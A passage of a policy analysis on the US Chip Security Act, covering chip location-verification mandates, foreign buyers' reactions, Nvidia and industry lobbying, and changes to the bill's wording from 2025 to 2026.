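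The warning about American influence is more plausible. Nvidia says its absence from China has helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers, which they can use to challenge it elsewhere. As more programmers learn to write software for Huawei's chips, for example, other customers have more reason to buy those chips. But Nvidia attributes its competitors' gains to export controls as a whole, and a location mandate would add to those gains only if it drove away customers who can still buy American chips.

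### Evidence from buyers outside China

Buyers in the Gulf have accepted security conditions to get Nvidia's chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Because the government set these conditions, they resemble a mandate more closely than Nvidia's own software does. But they applied to two large, state-backed companies that badly wanted the chips, and a smaller buyer might have refused.

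Nvidia warns investors that licensing can encourage customers in the Middle East and elsewhere to consider suppliers from China, Europe and Israel. It doesn't name a customer that has switched. It also blames delays, uncertainty and more difficult technical support, which a location check would not necessarily cause.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips from its territory. It acted under American pressure, but the rule suggests that its government finds some controls on diversion acceptable. Richard Rudometkin, the server seller who complained about the new American licensing rules, also told Martin that if the extra work helped "get product into the right people's hands, then I'm all for it".

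Distrust of American technology seems most likely to affect sales in Europe. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of fears of American control through its software and partly because of rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. The comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check, because a country that loses software support for its fighters could lose the use of them, while a chip that fails a location check would keep working.

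Nvidia's new requirement has raised more ordinary questions in Germany. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, explained to companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds what data Fleet Intelligence collects and what they should clarify. Such questions could slow a contract without ending it. No foreign neocloud appears to have publicly refused the software or cancelled an order over it, but the requirement is only days old.

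### Why buyers might stay

Supporters of a mandate can argue that honest buyers have little to hide about which country their chips are in. A cloud company that advertises a data centre in Johor, for example, reveals almost nothing new by proving that its chips are in Malaysia.

This is a better defence of a simple ping than of everything the bill permits. A foreign defence ministry, for example, might object to appearing in the register of chip users that Commerce could keep. But a narrowly written mandate could be less intrusive than Fleet Intelligence, which collects much more than a ping needs. The bill would be easier to defend abroad if Commerce specified the minimum information a company had to collect.

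Buyers also have few alternatives. AMD would have to follow the same law, so switching to it would not avoid the checks. Transformer described Huawei in 2025 as far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, although China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips the following year. Beijing is also pushing Chinese companies to use domestic chips, which leaves fewer for export. The European and Israeli firms that CSIS mentions do not sell data-centre AI chips at close to Nvidia's scale.

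The shortage of alternatives may not last. A government that plans to build data centres over ten years may care more about what Huawei can supply in 2030 than what it can supply now. The government could buy Nvidia's chips today while paying its programmers to make their software run on other hardware, and Nvidia would not lose the sales until years later.

Some customers will accept checks because they cannot get the chips otherwise. G42 and Humain, for example, may have been unable to get chips without agreeing to security conditions. But a buyer in a country that already gets American chips freely would see the checks only as an extra obligation.

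### Whether a government order is different

Flynn's argument applies whether or not customers' fears are justified. A customer may accept monitoring software as part of a supplier's service contract but see the same software as surveillance if the American government orders it.

The H20 episode partly supports him. Chinese officials cited proposals in Congress before any had become law, and Nvidia's denial did not persuade them to welcome the chip. An accurate explanation of how a ping works might do as little to reassure a foreign politician who already distrusts Washington.

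But the difference between a government mandate and a tool supplied by the seller has narrowed. A customer who fears Washington already has reason to worry about Fleet Intelligence, since Nvidia now requires it for use in American government audits. Chinese state media have also criticized Nvidia's voluntary measures. In mid-November, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quoted a Beijing researcher who said the company's new compliance committee might lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and a gradual loss of its competitive edge. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in making American chips look risky to buy.

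A law could even reassure some customers, since they could read exactly what it required, and Congress would have to vote to change it. The current draft loses much of this advantage because it lets the Commerce Department add stronger mechanisms later, and buyers would have to guess what those might be.

### What would settle the question

Both sides can use Nvidia's requirement to test their predictions. If location checks drive customers away, foreign neoclouds should start buying a larger share of their chips from suppliers that don't require the checks. Foreign universities and manufacturers, which Nvidia's requirement does not cover, should change their buying less.

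Nvidia's published accounts are too broad to show whether a mandate drives away foreign customers. The $47.5 billion category combines American customers with foreign ones, and neoclouds with other businesses. It grew by 195 per cent in a year, so it could keep growing even if dozens of foreign neoclouds left.

Other events could also affect total sales and obscure the effect of a verification requirement. The November 2026 export rules restricted chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia, and rentals to Chinese companies. CRN, the trade publication that Martin writes for, also reported that Nvidia's partners had seen early signs that the investigation of Huang was unnerving customers. Sales to European neoclouds would provide a cleaner test, because these companies must use Fleet Intelligence but are not in the five countries. Even there, the share of new orders that goes to non-American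 chips would be more informative than total sales, since a neocloud that can no longer rent to Moonshot may need fewer GPUs.

Congress could ask Nvidia how many foreign neoclouds refused to enrol, how many orders they cancelled, and what reasons they gave. It would need at least a year of data after the requirement starts, because companies order these chips months in advance. If many customers left, that would be strong evidence against a mandate, since customers who reject a seller's check are unlikely to accept a government's. If few left, Flynn could still say that a law would bother them more, but he would need to identify buyers who accept Nvidia's software and would refuse the same check if American law required it.

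## How the industry lobbied and what changed in the bill

The Chip Security Act has become easier to comply with since May 2025, though the chip industry has not stopped it. The requirement would start after a year instead of 180 days, and Commerce could accept audits in place of location software. It is hard to tell whether lobbying produced these changes, because the most important ones appeared before the industry's main public objections.

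### Registered lobbyists and their spending

Companies that employ lobbyists to influence the US government must file a public report every quarter. In its report for January to March 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $1.29 million in lobbying expenses and named both the House and Senate versions of the Chip Security Act. It also named the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit sales of the most powerful chips to China, and the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns renting chips over the internet.

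The lobbying disclosure form does not require a company to break down its spending by bill or report which side it took. Nvidia's $1.29 million also covered lobbying on energy, labour, competition policy and defence, so the Chip Security Act could account for most of the total or very little of it.

The report lists five in-house lobbyists. One of them, Zachary Isakowitz, used to be legislative director for Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House committee that approved the bill in March. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, Isakowitz had also lobbied for SIA, and two of the others had represented Intel. Such connections help a company reach policymakers, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed the bill for Nvidia.

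Nvidia reported spending close to $1 million on lobbying in a single quarter of 2025, according to Zafar in *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against "my bill", Faisal reports. Banks meant the GAIN AI Act, a different measure from 2025. Nvidia would spend just under $4 million a year at the quarterly rate Zafar found, and about $5.2 million at the early 2026 rate. Banks's figure is therefore plausible as Nvidia's total for a year, but probably too high for one bill.

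Nvidia also hired an outside firm, The Nickles Group, which reported $320,000 over four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *NVIDIA Corporation*. Chip security laws are among the subjects listed for Nvidia. Nvidia's own totals should already include the $320,000, because companies with in-house lobbyists are supposed to count what they pay outside firms.

SEMI, the trade body for suppliers to chip factories, has also lobbied on the bill. SEMI (2026) reported spending $470,000 on lobbying from April to June 2026 and listed the Chip Security Act as one of 11 bills in the trade category alone. SEMI and Nvidia calculated their spending using different legal definitions of lobbying, so the two amounts are not strictly comparable.

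None of these figures is an official annual total. They also exclude AMD and SIA, which report separately, so they do not measure the chip lobby's total spending since 2024.

Money probably did not limit Nvidia's campaign. At its revenue rate for the October 2026 quarter, the company takes in $1.29 million in about a minute and a half. Its access to decision-makers probably mattered more.

### Private talks and access to the White House

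The industry's public opposition consisted mainly of the associations' July 2025 letter, SIA's March 2026 statement and David Reber's blog post against kill switches.

Nvidia was apparently more accommodating in private. Bill Foster, the Democratic sponsor, says the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do what the bill required. This may not have conflicted with Nvidia's public opposition. A company that opposes a bill still has good reason to help its drafters, because it will have to comply with it if it passes.

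Huang also had access to President Trump that few other executives have. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how he bypassed the bureaucracy and made deals directly with Trump. When a reporter asked Trump in August 2025 about Huang's wish to sell China a weaker version of a new chip, Trump replied, "I think he's coming to see me again about that."

Little of this would appear in the lobbying reports. Nvidia's filing shows that its lobbyists contacted two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, but it does not list Huang as a lobbyist. The law generally counts employees as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work, so a chief executive can meet the president several times without counting as one.

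The White House helped the industry most clearly on the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Banks's export-control language was in the Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill, and SIA urged congressional leaders to remove it, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights ‘America First’ export control proposal*. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, led an effort to drop the GAIN AI Act. By November 2025 the White House office that deals with Congress was supporting him, Axios reported.

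Congressional negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. Accounts of that win do not show that Nvidia or the White House also kept out the Chip Security Act.

Nvidia tried the same route in 2026, this time with AMD. Both companies asked the White House and senior Commerce officials to get chip provisions in the new defence bill removed or softened, according to a Politico report summarised in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Huang was due at the White House on 29 September, the day Politico published the report, to discuss AI with Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. A week earlier, Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

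Mills's account is the best public evidence that AMD has lobbied over the Chip Security Act, but it is ambiguous. It lists the companies' targets as the AI Overwatch Act and "proposed modifications to the Chip Security Act". They may have objected to the whole bill, or only to changes that would have made it stricter.

### How the wording changed

When Huizenga introduced the bill, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) said it would require chipmakers to include location technology in a chip before exporting it. Later versions gave companies more ways to comply. The table compares five versions. Its sources are the House Rules Committee's marked-up redraft for the first two, the U.S. House of Representatives' copy of the August 2025 amendment for the third, and Rehman's quotations for the fourth.

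| Version | Rule due after | What would have to protect a chip | Alternatives to a location check by software | Reports to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | Physical mechanisms, with no examples | Compulsory, on "credible information" |
| Redraft, 15 July 2025 | 1 year | Chips "secured by" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | On-site audits; certification by a US company | Compulsory, on "credible information" |
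| Defence bill amendment, 29 August 2025 | 1 year | Chips "secured by" a mechanism that "permits location verification" | On-site audits; certification by a US company | Compulsory, on "credible information" |
| Committee text, March 2026 | 1 year | A mechanism for "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | On-site audits, among other options | Compulsory |
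| Defence bill amendment, 28 June 2026 | 1 year | "Reliable verification", as far as it agrees with Commerce's own report | On-site audits; company attestation | Commerce decides |

The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" matters because a manufacturer outfits a chip by putting something in it, while an inspector who visits twice a year can help secure a chip without touching its software. The original definition included physical mechanisms, but a company could not have been confident that an inspector's visit counted as a mechanism the chip was "outfitted with".

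The purpose of the check also changed, from verifying a chip's location in the 2025 drafts to verifying whether it had gone illegally to a barred country in the committee text of March 2026. The new wording suits a ping, which can rule out a country but not give an address, and is less demanding for customers.

Some of the other changes were smaller than they looked. In the July redraft, Huizenga changed later "requirements" to "incentives" in one passage about stronger mechanisms, but a few paragraphs further on, the bill still obliged Commerce to require any stronger mechanism it found appropriate.

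The August draft strengthened the July redraft's offer of faster licensing by dropping the word "potentially", but the offer was gone by June 2026.

The August draft also left out the original bill's requirement that officials study ways to check what a chip is computing and ways to alter illegally acquired chips.

### Whether lobbying explains the changes

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from SIA, lengthened the bill's deadlines, but offers no evidence. Neither the associations' letter nor Reber's post could have prompted the redraft that contains the one-year deadline and the audit option, because the redraft is dated 15 July 2025, six days before the letter and three weeks before the post.

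Earlier private talks could still have influenced the redraft, and some of its details suggest that someone in the industry gave advice. For example, it exempts contract manufacturers and lets American companies certify that their own chips are accounted for. Affected companies tend to raise details like these, though a congressional office could have thought of both without help.

Huizenga's amendment of 29 August is a better test of the letter's effect, because it came 39 days after the letter, which left time for changes. The associations had asked for a NIST review before any law, but the amendment did not include one. They had called the reporting duty burdensome, but the amendment kept the same "credible information" threshold. They had also objected that some data centres have poor internet connections, but the July redraft already allowed audits. The letter therefore had almost no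 visible effect on the text, though it may have helped persuade other members of Congress not to hurry.

The case that industry influenced the bill is stronger in 2026. Between March and June, the drafters made the reports to BIS optional and tied the first rule to a study by Commerce, which partly resembles the review the associations wanted. SIA had publicly opposed the bill in early March, and Nvidia's filing shows it lobbied on the bill that quarter.

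The same changes have other plausible explanations. Commerce would have to write and enforce the rule, so its officials may have wanted more discretion. A deadline of 180 days is also short for a federal regulation that needs public comment. And a bill needs approval from more committees to join the defence package, and their members may have had their own doubts.

Some of the changes went against the industry, so chipmakers probably did not control the drafting. The June text lowered the threshold for a report and required Commerce to give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven, before waiving the requirements. In September, ITI was still asking for the bill to be removed from the defence package, which suggests that its members had not got what they wanted.

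Neither Huizenga nor Cotton appears to have explained publicly why the deadline doubled or who asked for the audit option. Foster confirms that there were technical talks with Nvidia, but in his published account he does not connect them to any particular change. A sponsor's explanation, or the written comments that companies sent to the drafters, would be much better evidence of why the bill changed than the dates are.

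Private advice from industry probably led to some of the changes in the redraft, but the public campaign had little effect on it. Such advice can also improve a law, as the audit option improved this one for isolated data centres.

### Two attempts to use the defence bill

Huizenga's August 2025 amendment did not become part of that year's defence law. Industry lobbying may have contributed, but the draft was also unfinished, which made it easy to leave out of a large bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' copy still contains a question from the drafters about the proposed register of chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The draft would also have given Commerce two years to carry out an assessment but required it to report the results within one.

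Whatever its cause, the omission helped the bill's opponents a lot. If Congress had passed the August draft in December 2025, the first requirement would be due this month. It will not be due for another year if Congress passes the June draft now.

The industry's lobbying was much less successful in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, three weeks after SIA's statement. A voice vote does not record individual votes, so it is unclear how many members had doubts, but the lobbying had not produced a majority against the bill.

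In July, the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were set to be added to the Senate's defence bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senators in charge of the bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government objected.

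The defence bill was still not final in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with one that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee. Nvidia and AMD therefore had several months to seek changes, and they did so.

Their access to the White House helped them less after the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal led Huang to resign in November, but he was chief executive again by the time he testified in December. On 12 November Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" about limiting China's access to advanced chips, and that he agreed with it, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Huang had been due to meet Johnson and Trump at the White House six weeks earlier.

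Reuters also reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nvidia had been asking his department for help, but he was no longer in a strong position to give it.

The scandal probably made it harder for undecided lawmakers to side with Nvidia, but the bill already had most of the support it needed by then. The committee vote, the July agreement and the first charges in the Supermicro case had all come months earlier.

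### The bill's present standing

The last important approval came from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On 3 December he backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The quoted passage does not name the bills, but Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies them as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill.

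As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, though Bloomberg reported that it could appear that week. The June amendment is therefore still the best guide to the wording of the Chip Security Act, but that wording could have changed in the talks. Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act in the same talks. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the softened version would require them to get American permission.

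Faisal's summary describes the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies could still comply without a ping. Senator Warren gave a broader description at the hearing, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Foreign customers may hear her description first, but it goes well beyond the June draft, which covers only data-centre products and does not require a tag.

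The AI Overwatch Act now also contains language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. If that language survives, Congress would address rental and smuggling in the same package, and the associations could no longer object that lawmakers had ignored rental.

Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and send it to Trump. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a company that wants to stop the Chip Security Act now has to get it removed before the vote or persuade the president to reject the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.
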